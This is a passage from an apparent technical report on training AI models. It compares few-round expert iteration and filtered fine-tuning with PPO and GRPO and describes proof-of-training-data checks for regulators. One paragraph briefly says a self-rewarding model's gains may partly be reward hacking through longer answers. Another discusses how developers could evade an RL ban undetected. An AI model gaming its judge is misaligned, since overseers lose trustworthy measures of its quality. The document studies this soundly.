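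Training on four μ-GRPO datasets could comply with per-round commitment. But unlike the files in the earlier worked example, these files contain low-scoring responses, a score for every response and the original probability of every token. The training code also uses an RL loss. An inspector who read either the files or the code would have good reason to suspect RL.

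## Experiments that set a few rounds against PPO or GRPO

Tian and colleagues kept an RL loss and reduced the number of datasets to four. Other researchers have replaced the RL loss with SFT on filtered answers. They run a few rounds and compare the resulting model with one trained by PPO or GRPO. Their results conflict, with two rounds beating PPO in one experiment and three rounds falling 15 points short of it in another.

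PPO limits how far each update moves the policy. It also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so a prompt has no effect on the weights if every response to it gets the same reward.

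### Two rounds that beat PPO

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K word problems. They first fine-tuned the models on human solutions. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 answers per question in each round, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and trained the original pretrained model on the rest. Accuracy peaked after two rounds.

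The table gives percent accuracy on the GSM8K test. In the last two columns, a problem counts as solved if any of 96 attempts is correct.

| Training | 7B, one attempt | 13B, one attempt | 7B, 96 attempts | 13B, 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration, two rounds | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| PPO, rewarded for correct answers | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
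| PPO, with a learned reward model added | 46 | 51 | 79 | 83 |

PPO used far fewer samples than expert iteration. It reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 rollouts, generated in batches of 1,024, so it had refreshed its data about 60 times. Two rounds of expert iteration on GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions took about 1.4 million rollouts. Both methods still needed about a day of training, because PPO's memory requirements slowed it down.

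Havrilla and colleagues also started from pretrained models given no human solutions except two examples in the prompt. Expert iteration then needed four or five rounds, and it raised GSM8K accuracy from 5% to 31% for the smaller model and from 3% to 40% for the larger one. PPO scored one point higher with both models. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, expert iteration scored 58% with the smaller model and 69% with the larger one, compared with 44% and 51% for PPO.

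"Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning" suggests that PPO had little advantage over expert iteration because neither method explored much. Given 96 attempts at each problem, most models of the same size solved a similar share of the problems, however they had been trained. The variety of solutions grew during the first two rounds of expert iteration and then levelled off. If a model only has to become more reliable at what it can already do, two rounds of training, each on a large fixed dataset, may be enough.

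This comparison used a checker that was always right. Havrilla and colleagues note that PPO did better than methods like expert iteration in earlier work with learned reward models. They suggest that PPO's clipping and KL penalty keep it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, while expert iteration has no such protection. Sun and colleagues expected the opposite because iterative training has few rounds. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

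### Three rounds that fell short

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's pretraining data. The data included up to three synthetic sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format: a Python function, code between special tags, or ordinary prose. They then trained the models on GSM8K questions.

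A model with 150 million parameters trained with PPO switched almost entirely to one format during its first pass through the questions, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. Three rounds of expert iteration produced only a mild shift toward one format. When the starting model's pretraining data repeated the Python set eight times, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%.

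Expert iteration lost to PPO even though it drew more samples per question. It drew 64 in each of three rounds, for a total of 192, while PPO drew eight on each of ten passes, for a total of 80. But PPO's settings imply that it used more than a thousand batches of fresh responses. Zhao and colleagues also ran two rounds on models with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy improved only marginally, and the shift in format was again modest.

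They think this may be a benefit, because a method that changes the model less may preserve the variety of its answers. It is also some evidence that a few rounds can fail to reproduce a side effect of RL as well as part of its gains. Lanchantin and colleagues found a sharp loss of variety even when they refreshed the data only every 100 updates, but they used DPO and their runs probably used more datasets.

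Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a smaller gap in the same direction when training Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems. In a typical problem, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers in several steps, then give a count, sum or median. The main comparison used 73 prompts that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

| Training on the 73 prompts | Times the data was generated | Rollouts | Test accuracy |
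|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.3% |
| SFT on correct answers, one round | 1 | 14,016 | 66.9% |
| SFT on correct answers, three rounds | 3 | 14,016 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 19,200 | 77.8% |

Three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between one round and GRPO, or about 30%. This share is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and because the three-round version took more training steps than the one-round version. Chaudhry added the three-round version after seeing the main results, but recorded a prediction of a small gain before running it.

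GRPO's lead over one round is firmer. Chaudhry registered that comparison in advance and tried nine settings for each one-round dataset, but only one published recipe for GRPO. GRPO also won by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other prompt sets, where both methods had the same number of rollouts. GRPO's models hit the length limit more often, which counts as a wrong answer, but GRPO still led when all such cases were scored in the way least favourable to it.

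GRPO did not teach the model to solve new kinds of problem here. With 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model already solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. The task therefore mainly required the model to become more reliable. Based on Havrilla and colleagues' results, one would expect three rounds to succeed at such a task, but they fell short in this experiment.

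### RAFT with more than a hundred datasets

The best-known result in favour of filtered SFT comes from *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, with PPO and GRPO on about 860,000 mathematics problems, with each method tuned separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Method | Trains on wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
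|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model but was four points behind GRPO. RAFT++ closed nearly all of that gap. It still trains only on correct answers, but it multiplies each token's contribution by an importance ratio, the correction that plain SFT omits, and clips that ratio as PPO does. Both parts seem necessary, because a version with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

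Xiong and colleagues trained in many small rounds rather than a few large ones. In each iteration, they sampled four responses to each of 1,024 prompts from the current model and trained on them in batches of 512. One pass through the 4,096 responses allows at most eight updates, or two if the batch size counts prompts. They describe the first 100 to 200 iterations as the early stage of training, so a full run used well over a hundred datasets.

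With a refresh interval of eight or less, RAFT is close to on-policy training. The result therefore shows that a developer can replace GRPO's loss with one close to SFT and lose very little, provided that the data stays fresh. It doesn't show that three or four datasets are enough. The version that matched GRPO was RAFT++, which matters for inspection because its training program needs the original probability of every token, while plain RAFT needs only the text.

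### What wrong answers contribute

RAFT++ and GRPO shared the same prompts, refresh schedule and most settings, so the difference between their scores is a fair estimate of what GRPO gained from training on wrong answers. At the end of training, that difference was less than a point on either model. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its answers later became less varied, which Xiong and colleagues think limited its exploration, and GRPO overtook it. When they loosened the upper clipping limit on the Llama model, RAFT++ kept more variety and did better late in training. Wrong answers may therefore help partly by keeping the model from settling too early on a few ways of answering.

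Training on wrong answers can also do harm. In this experiment REINFORCE gave them a reward of −1, so it lowered the probability of every response to a prompt that the model always failed. Removing those prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. Also removing the prompts that the model always solved brought it level with GRPO, at 56.4% on the Qwen model. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little. GRPO ignores both kinds of prompt automatically, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this accounts for most of its advantage over REINFORCE.

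Chaudhry tested a simple change to filtered SFT that this conclusion suggests, which is to choose prompts the way GRPO does. Training on only the 73 prompts with mixed results gave an accuracy 2.7 points lower than training on the full set of 100. The change was predicted to recover most of GRPO's lead.

According to Chaudhry's summary, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a larger role for wrong answers. Training only on correct answers made a single attempt more accurate but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Training only against wrong answers often matched full GRPO.

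### Software repair and web tasks

For tasks with many steps, researchers have mostly used filtered SFT to prepare a model for RL, which makes the two hard to compare. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to fix reported bugs in real software. In each attempt the model reads files, runs commands and edits code, sometimes over dozens of steps, and succeeds if its final fix passes a set of tests.

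They ran the starting model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks, then trained it for one pass on the 6,548 attempts that succeeded, about 9% of the total. They then ran more than 100 iterations of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with ten new attempts per task in each iteration. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, and on newer tasks from June 2025.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | June 2025 tasks |
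|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| After one round of filtered SFT | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage of RL | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage of RL | 39.0% | 31.7% |

One round produced a third of the total gain on SWE-bench Verified. This result does not set an upper or lower limit on what several rounds could do, because RL started from the model that the round had produced and used many more attempts, and Golubev and colleagues did not run a second round for comparison. Before the first round, the model's main problem was badly formatted commands, and the researchers excluded steps with formatting errors from the SFT loss. Much of the first gain may therefore have come from learning to use the tools, which a second round could not repeat.

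Some developers discard attempts that exceed the model's length limit, to reduce noise in the reward. In this project, many of those attempts came from the agent getting stuck repeating itself. Discarding them meant that training never penalised the repetition, so it could become more common. SFT on successful attempts discards all failures, so it can't penalise this behaviour directly either.

Training on a single dataset can raise scores much more when a stronger model writes the data. In Golubev and colleagues' comparison with other projects, SWE-agent-LM-32B rose from 14.3% to 40.2% on the same test after training on a stronger model's solutions, about as high as their own agent scored after RL. The two projects used different starting models, so the comparison shows only that an agent can reach such scores without RL.

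*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) similarly trains a model to imitate a stronger one and then continues with GRPO. The example of the ten locked doors suggested that long tasks might need more rounds than mathematics does. The gains from RL in software repair are consistent with that, but testing it properly would require continuing the filtered rounds for as long as the RL.

### Why the results disagree

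The table puts the experiments on single-response problems side by side. The tests differ, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Starting model | Datasets | Samples per question in each | Restart from the base model? | Filtered SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 2 | 96 | Yes | 48% | 46% (best PPO) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Their own, 150M | 3 | 64 | Yes | Below 45% | 60% (PPO) |
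| Chaudhry | Qwen3-4B | 3 | 64 | No | 70.1% | 77.8% (GRPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Over 100 | 4 | No | 52.3% | 56.3% (GRPO) |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that expert iteration changed their models' format so slowly because each round restarted from the base model, but they did not test a version that continued from the latest checkpoint. Restarting can't fully explain the accuracy gaps. Havrilla and colleagues also restarted, reported that doing so was crucial for the best results, and beat PPO. Chaudhry continued from the previous round's weights and still fell well short of GRPO.

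**Samples per question.** The three experiments with few rounds all drew 192 samples per question in total, in two rounds of 96 or three of 64, so this number cannot explain why one succeeded and the other two failed. When Havrilla and colleagues drew four samples per question per round instead of 96, expert iteration needed more rounds but far fewer samples overall, and its final accuracy was only a few points lower.

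Xiong and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of leaving wrong answers out of training, and they find it is small when the data is always fresh. It could be larger with stale data. The remaining 7.7-point gap in Chaudhry's experiment combines the effects of missing wrong answers, less frequent data updates, a lower learning rate and fewer rollouts, which the experiment can't separate.

Chaudhry kept every correct answer, and a model produces more correct answers to easy questions, so hard questions were underrepresented in the training data. About a third of the full set of 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. On the hard third of the test, the starting model scored 29%, GRPO on the 73 prompts scored 53%, and none of the one-round models reached 30%. Limiting the number of examples per prompt,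 as ReST-EM does, might have narrowed the gap. Chaudhry suggests this but did not try it.

The starting model's strength alone does not explain the pattern. Qwen3-4B is much newer and stronger than Llama 2 7B, yet three rounds did worse against RL on Qwen3-4B. What the model has already learned may matter more. Havrilla and colleagues found that PPO raised accuracy from 36% to 43% when the model had received only half the usual training on human solutions, and from 41% to 44% after the full amount. The 150-million-parameter model had already been trained on millions of synthetic solutions to similar problems, so training on its own correct answers may have added little, though this is conjecture.

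Havrilla and colleagues' settings may have weakened PPO. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and their KL penalty was 50 times the one Zhao and colleagues normally used. Havrilla and colleagues found a penalty of that size necessary to prevent collapse, and they acknowledge that a better sampling schedule might have helped. PPO also trailed GRPO by almost four points in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, where plain RAFT nearly matched PPO. Beating PPO may be easier than matching GRPO, but nobody has rerun the Llama 2 experiment with a stronger RL method to test this.

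These results and those in the previous section fit another explanation, that a developer may be able to give up fresh data or wrong answers with little loss in performance, but not both. Tian and colleagues matched standard GRPO with four datasets that included wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues nearly matched it without wrong answers, but with more than a hundred datasets. The runs that clearly lost had neither wrong answers nor many datasets. DPO fits this explanation less well, because it uses wrong answers and still lost several points in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs with a single dataset. A direct test would run three rounds with and without wrong answers on the same prompts, and compare both with the same GRPO run.

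## Records of gains round by round

Many researchers run one loop for several rounds and score each new checkpoint, but do not train a second model with RL for comparison. Their records therefore can't show how close the loop comes to RL, but they do show how quickly the gains shrink and how much improvement a developer would lose by stopping after one, two or three rounds. In most of these records, the first round brings a large part of the improvement. Developers of models that operate computers usually mix in human help, stronger models or RL, so records are scarcest for these models, which matter most for rules about agents.

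### Five generations of a planning model

The most complete record comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who also proved the link between filtered SFT and REINFORCE described earlier. They trained Qwen3 4B on three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), scheduling the work of robots on Mars (Rovers), and pushing boxes to their goals without trapping them in corners (Sokoban). Each kind had 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty.

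In each round, or generation, the latest model attempted every task once, and a program checked whether its plan worked. The researchers pooled the correct plans with those from earlier generations, kept the shortest plan for each task, and fine-tuned the original Qwen model on these plans. The table gives the average number of tasks solved over three runs of the whole process.

| Domain | Starting model | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
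|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 148.6 | 142.0 | 154.0 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 206.6 | 192.3 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 96.6 |

Over five generations, the number of solved tasks rose by 196% in Blocksworld and Sokoban and by 401% in Rovers. The first generation supplied a little over half of the final gain in Blocksworld and Rovers, and 40% in Sokoban. By the third, the model had made almost all of its gain in Blocksworld and Rovers, and three quarters in Sokoban. The researchers continued to ten generations and saw smaller improvements after the fifth. Even the fifth generation solved only 10% to 21% of the tasks, so a lack of unsolved tasks does not explain the slowdown.

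Later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the starting model's correct plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. Plan length showed no clear trend on tasks that two generations both solved, so the longer plans came from harder tasks. Reasoning often grows much longer in RL, but it did not here. The filter may be one reason, because it broke ties between equally short plans in favour of the one with less reasoning.

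Corrêa and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks, so the scores don't show how well the models would do on new puzzles. But memorisation can't explain all of the results, because the fifth generation trained on correct plans for 356 Blocksworld tasks and still solved only about 154, so it often failed to repeat a plan it had seen. Extra sampling doesn't explain the size of that dataset either, because five passes by the starting model, at about 52 solved tasks each, could have solved at most about 260 different tasks.

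Corrêa and colleagues also ran the Blocksworld loop without a filter, training on wrong plans as well as right ones. The first generation gained 19 tasks, compared with 58 with the filter, and the fifth solved 79, compared with 154, although it had 11 times as much training data. They attribute the gain without the filter to a better grasp of the puzzle's formal language and of the instructions. About a third of the first generation's improvement with the filter may therefore not have depended on reward.

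### Users as the filter

The experiment is meant to model a process that may already happen by accident. People who ask a chatbot for code or a travel plan are more likely to post the result online if it works. Developers then collect text from the web, so the next model learns from its predecessor's better outputs. Corrêa and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was trained on web data from after GPT-3's release, which included GPT-3 outputs that users had chosen to share.

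Each product release then acts as a round, and users' choices act as an implicit reward. That reward depends on what people share, which may differ from what they would say they want. Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in users' choices could build up across releases. An inspector would have trouble finding such a loop, because the developer could truthfully say that it had trained on a fixed web dataset and never filtered its own model's outputs.

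The effect is probably much weaker in practice than in the experiment, where the training data consisted entirely of the model's own correct plans. Most web text comes from other sources, and Corrêa and colleagues do not estimate how much of a real training set comes from an earlier model. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that mixing in enough data from the starting model limits how far repeated training can change the model. Ordinary web text may impose a similar limit.

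A robot-teaching experiment comes closer to training with real users. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), Liang, Xia and colleagues had 35 people without technical training teach robots by chat, mostly in simulation. Google's PaLM 2-S wrote the robot's code, and the user watched the result, suggested corrections, and finally marked the session as a success or a failure. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 299 successful sessions and reworded copies of them.

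The first round of training raised the success rate on tasks outside the training set from 39.4% to 66.3% for a version that learned to predict the rest of the conversation, and to 59.4% for one that learned to produce the final code directly. Liang and colleagues then collected sessions with the improved models and trained again. After this second round, the two success rates on the same unseen tasks were 1.9 and 4.7 points lower. With about 350 sessions per model, changes of that size are probably noise. Liang and colleagues suggest that the second dataset was too similar to the first, or too small, to teach the model anything new.

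### Theorem provers

Formal mathematical proofs suit these loops well because a program such as Lean can check every step. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter prover from competition problems to the mathematics of optimisation. Training the model directly on proofs translated from textbooks made it worse, apparently because the proofs' style was unfamiliar. The researchers then had the model search for its own proofs of known theorems, trained it on the textbook material and the proofs that Lean accepted, and repeated the search with the new model.

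The share of test problems the prover solved in one attempt rose from 13.25% to 28.75% after two rounds. The first round gave the largest gain, and each later round added less. Li and colleagues think expert iteration quickly yields solutions to the easy and moderate problems, and the remaining problems need long proofs that leave little room for error.

Training on failures improved the score further. During a search, the model tries many steps that Lean accepts but that don't lead to a proof. Ordinary DPO on pairs of good and bad steps raised the score to 31.00%. A version that specifically penalised valid but useless steps, and gave less weight to tokens to which the reference model assigned low probability, reached 37.75%. This is consistent with the previous section's suggestion that a loop with few datasets needs wrong answers to make up for having so few.

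Gains don't always shrink from round to round. *OProver* (2026) reports the share of MiniF2F test problems that its provers solved within 32 attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 79.5% to 86.2%, 87.0% and 91.8% over three rounds, so stopping after the second round, which added only 0.8 points, would have missed a 4.8-point gain in the third. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 84.7% to 88.1% and then 93.3%. Each round also added proofs to a library the prover can consult, which may account for some of the improvement.

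In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned to rewrite existing proofs through repeated rounds of preference training. It was best at reducing a proof's dependencies after two rounds, and at making proofs shorter or more modular after three. Later rounds either didn't improve the model or made it worse.

Some developers nevertheless run many more rounds. *MPS-Prover* (2025) used 26 rounds of expert iteration, which produced proofs of more than 30,000 theorems. Rounds can be short enough to make this practical. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), writing 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements took 6 hours on 64 H100 chips, and one pass of training took about 12 hours on 4. At that pace, 26 rounds would take about 20 days. Generation used eight times as many chip-hours as training, so an inspector looking for a loop might notice the generation more easily than the training.

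Goedel-Prover's first dataset came from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model already trained with RL. The developers used this dataset to train the base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and they restarted from that base version in every later round. The fixed dataset could pass on some of what the RL-trained model had learned, as could the saved GRPO rollouts that Chen and colleagues reused for SFT.

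Researchers sometimes call such loops on-policy. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a prover to repair its own failed proofs. As the prover improves, it makes different mistakes, so it needs to practice repairing new ones. The paper says its expert-iteration dataset "realizes on-policy training of the prover", though by this report's definition only the first update of each round is on-policy.

In *BFS-Prover* (2025), the average length of the proofs the model found tended to rise over the rounds, much as plan length did for Corrêa and colleagues. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes one round of expert iteration on a prover. The share of theorems solved rose from 30.0% to 40.3% with 16 attempts, but only from 55.6% to 58.6% with about 4,000. This suggests that the round mostly made the model more reliable on theorems it could already prove with enough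 attempts.

### A judge that learns and an expert to match

Chat has no automatic checker like Lean, so the measured gains depend on the judge. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, the model graded its own answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred its responses to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before DPO, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two, with no sign of levelling off. The model also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs.

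The average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and judges tend to prefer long answers, so some of the gain may be a form of reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison of their own. But accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. They also tried adding only the best answers to the training data, as filtered SFT does, and found that this didn't help.

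*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with a natural stopping point. An expert program, such as a poker solver, supplies a good action for each situation but no reasons. Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, writes several explanations of that action. A filter keeps the explanations that most increase the model's chance of choosing the expert's action, and the model trains on these explanations together with the action.

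Exploitability, the score used for the game-playing models, is the amount a perfect opponent could win from them, so lower is better. In Liar's Dice it fell from 0.818 to 0.019 in the first round and to 0.002 in the second. In the largest version of Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, it fell from 0.687 to 0.097 and then to 0.092.

Yang and colleagues stop at the first round in which the model matches the expert, and they accept any of three signs of this:

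- The model's choices are close to the expert's in every situation.
- A single answer is less exploitable than the best of several answers was in the round before.
- In a very large game, the average KL divergence from the expert falls to about 0.002.

The paper's own example of the second sign fails the test, because the Leduc model's score of 0.092 is worse than the earlier best-of-several score of 0.036. Training stopped after two rounds for most of the games. The rule works only when there is an expert to match, so it gives no end point for a loop that learns from an answer checker.

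For comparison, they ran ordinary expert iteration for three rounds. In the large Leduc game, exploitability was 0.501 after the first round and never got lower, while in Liar's Dice it fell from 0.671 to 0.156. They left out RL baselines such as GRPO, partly because expert iteration "already approximates a coarse-grained REINFORCE". That is a reasonable reading of the theory, but the experiments in the previous section show that three rounds can fall well short of GRPO.

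### Agents that operate computers

*CUA-Master* (2026) gives the most useful evidence on agents. It trains a model to carry out tasks on a computer, collecting new examples after each round. Over successive rounds, scores rose by more than 25 points on two tests, OSWorld-Verified and WeaveBench.

The developers compared sources for the new examples. When the latest model wrote them itself, as in the loops above, it improved only to a limited extent. Stronger models produced better training data in every round. Once SFT had nearly stopped helping on the simpler tasks, a final stage of RL added about 15 points on each of two harder tests, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. *CUA-Master* attributes this gain to the need for more exploration on those tests. The example of the ten locked doors also suggests that RL would help there, though a longer loop with more attempts per task might have achieved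 some of the same gain.

Other developers of such agents also combine several sources of training data. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes finding tasks that the current model still fails and collecting new demonstrations of them from stronger models and from people. Each SFT run restarts from the same checkpoint and is followed by RL on a refreshed set of tasks. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes repeated cycles in which the model produces new examples by rejection sampling or with human annotators, again alongside RL. In *ColorAgent* (2025), a phone agent trains on its own successful attempts and on failed ones after people correct the faulty steps.

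Two projects come closer to a pure loop. *UI-Voyager* (2026) uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one stage in training an agent to use graphical interfaces. Qwen models of several sizes generate the first dataset, then each round's model generates the data for the next. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) reports a 31% improvement in task completion on WebArena, a test of multi-step tasks on websites, after a model trained on data it had generated.

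Yang and colleagues found that a loop can also make an agent worse. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate stronger models at stacking cubes with a simulated robot arm, and it placed 54% of the cubes correctly in an average attempt. This fell to 50% after a round of expert iteration and to 35% after a round of LeAct. When they counted only the best of 64 attempts at each task, expert iteration lowered the score from 82% to 70%, while LeAct raised it to 89%. LeAct seems to have made the robot's attempts more varied but less successful on average.

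### First-round and total gains

The table covers the loops with figures for individual rounds, plus OptProver. The units differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task and measure | Source | Rounds | Gain in first round | Total gain | Where it levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, tasks solved | Corrêa and colleagues | 5 | 57.6 | 102.0 | After round 3 |
| Rovers, tasks solved | Corrêa and colleagues | 5 | 90.0 | 164.6 | After round 2 |
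| Sokoban, tasks solved | Corrêa and colleagues | 5 | 25.4 | 64.0 | After round 4 |
| Optimisation proofs, one attempt | Li and colleagues | 2 | Largest of any round | 15.5 points | Slower after round 1 |
| MiniF2F proofs, 8B model | *OProver* | 3 | 6.7 points | 12.3 points | Still rising |
| MiniF2F proofs, 32B model | *OProver* | 2 | 3.4 points | 8.6 points | Still rising |
| Chat, wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Yuan and colleagues | 2 of DPO | 5.4 points | 10.5 points | Still rising |
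| Liar's Dice, fall in exploitability | Yang and colleagues | 2 | 0.799 | 0.816 | Near zero at round 2 |
| Large Leduc game, fall in exploitability | Yang and colleagues | 2 | 0.590 | 0.595 | After round 1 |
| Robot code, success on unseen tasks | Liang and colleagues | 2 | 26.9 points | 25.0 points | After round 1 |

In every loop with figures, the first round produced about 40% or more of the total gain. This is less striking for the two-round loops, where an even split would give the first round half. The total also depends on when the researchers stopped, and three of the loops were still improving then.

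### Why loops stall

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a loop with a limited number of samples per round. More of a better model's answers pass the filter, which gives it more training data for the next round. This feedback can sustain improvement for a while, but they also predict that it eventually saturates. They prove that under some conditions, moving from easy tasks to hard ones gives better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture.

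Loops often seem to stall because the model runs out of new things to learn from a fixed set of prompts. *ImProver 2* attributes its plateau to this. Once the model had learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite a proof, later rounds produced fewer new ideas and more noisy examples. *HexIt* (2026), which uses expert iteration to divide three-dimensional shapes into blocks, found solutions for fewer new shapes each round and spent more of its effort improving old solutions. A developer who keeps adding suitable tasks, as in *Qwen-CUA*, might continue to see gains well past the point where these loops flattened out.

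Chance also affects when a loop stalls. *HexIt* ran the same procedure with two random seeds, and one run kept improving until round 5 while the other peaked at round 3. Most of the other records come from a single run, so a peak at round 2 or 3 only roughly predicts when another run would peak.

Published records probably make loops look better than they are. A loop that fails in its first round rarely becomes a paper, and the failures described here are mostly side results in papers about something that worked. Liang and colleagues describe their second round in one paragraph, and Yuan and colleagues put their failed attempt with only good answers in an appendix. Researchers also tend to report the best round. *HexIt* selects it for each seed, *ImProver 2* selects it separately for each measure, and Yang and colleagues report the best of up to three rounds.

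This bias matters less for a regulator than for a developer deciding whether to try a loop. A developer trying to get around a ban on RL would also run several loops and keep only the best checkpoint, so the published successes are a fair guide to what a determined developer could achieve, even if the average loop does worse.

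## Tests of whether a model was trained on the committed data

A digest does not show that the developer trained on the file, so a verifier also has to check that the committed data produced the model. Researchers have developed checks that work fairly well on small models, but a developer running repeated rounds can pass them honestly, because in each round it trains on the dataset it committed to.

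### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who owns a model. The person who trained the model can show how its weights changed during training, which a thief with only the final weights can't do. The prover saves checkpoints during training and records which examples went into each batch. The verifier then picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argue that faking this record by running the training backwards would take at least as much work as training the model.

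A proof can start from random weights or from weights that already have a valid proof. A developer could therefore prove a pretraining run first and add a proof for each later round of fine-tuning.

This standard suits ownership disputes, since a thief gains little by spending as much as the original training cost. It is too weak for a regulator, because a developer hiding forbidden data might spend more than that on a false record. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) also points out that proof-of-learning lacks rigorous security guarantees and that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on it.

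### Retraining a few segments

Proof-of-training-data, the stricter version that Choi and colleagues propose, aims to catch any cheating prover with a feasible amount of computing power. It requires that the reported checkpoints result from training on the reported data, and that the prover cannot feasibly find a second dataset that would yield the same final weights through honest training.

The prover hands over the training transcript, which lists the checkpoints in order. Call the checkpoints $W_0, W_1, W_2$ and so on, and call the training between two neighbours a segment. To check segment $i$, the verifier starts from $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data declared for that segment and obtains new weights $\hat W_i$. The segment passes if

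$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\big)} < \epsilon .$$

The numerator is the distance between the repeated result and the reported one. The denominator is the average distance that the weights moved in the two versions of the segment. The verifier must allow a small error $\epsilon$ because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

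Retraining a segment takes as much compute as the original training, and the verifier needs suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues therefore retrain only suspicious segments and a few random ones.

### Testing for fresh memorisation

For all the other segments, they rely on a cheaper test. A language model temporarily overfits to text it has just trained on, so it predicts that text a little better than similar text it has never seen. They measure the memorisation of an example $d$ by a checkpoint $W$ as

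$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \big(\text{average loss of } W \text{ on held-out examples}\big) - \big(\text{loss of } W \text{ on } d\big).$$

If the average held-out loss is 3.0 and the loss on $d$ is 2.9, the memorisation of $d$ is 0.1. For a single example, this value is weak evidence of training, because some texts are easier to predict than others. The verifier therefore measures how much memorisation rises between the checkpoints before and after the training segment.

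Suppose the verifier takes 100 examples that the prover assigned to segment 7. If the prover used them there, most should show a larger rise than the median example in the whole dataset. If the assignment is false, each has about a 50% chance of exceeding the median, so 65 or more would do so only about 0.2% of the time. The verifier can pool the counts from many segments, so it needs few examples from each.

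A similar comparison estimates how much declared data the prover left out. It sets a cutoff so that 10% of held-out examples have a smaller rise in memorisation. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so if the prover skipped half of a segment's data, at least 5% of the declared examples would fall below the cutoff. Dividing the share of declared examples below the cutoff by 10% gives an upper estimate of the fraction skipped.

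Choi and colleagues estimate that these tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier computes the equivalent of four losses for each example in a 1% sample, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the example. The estimate excludes segment retraining, which would add another 5.6% for just one segment in a run with 18 equal segments.

### How the dataset sets the random seed

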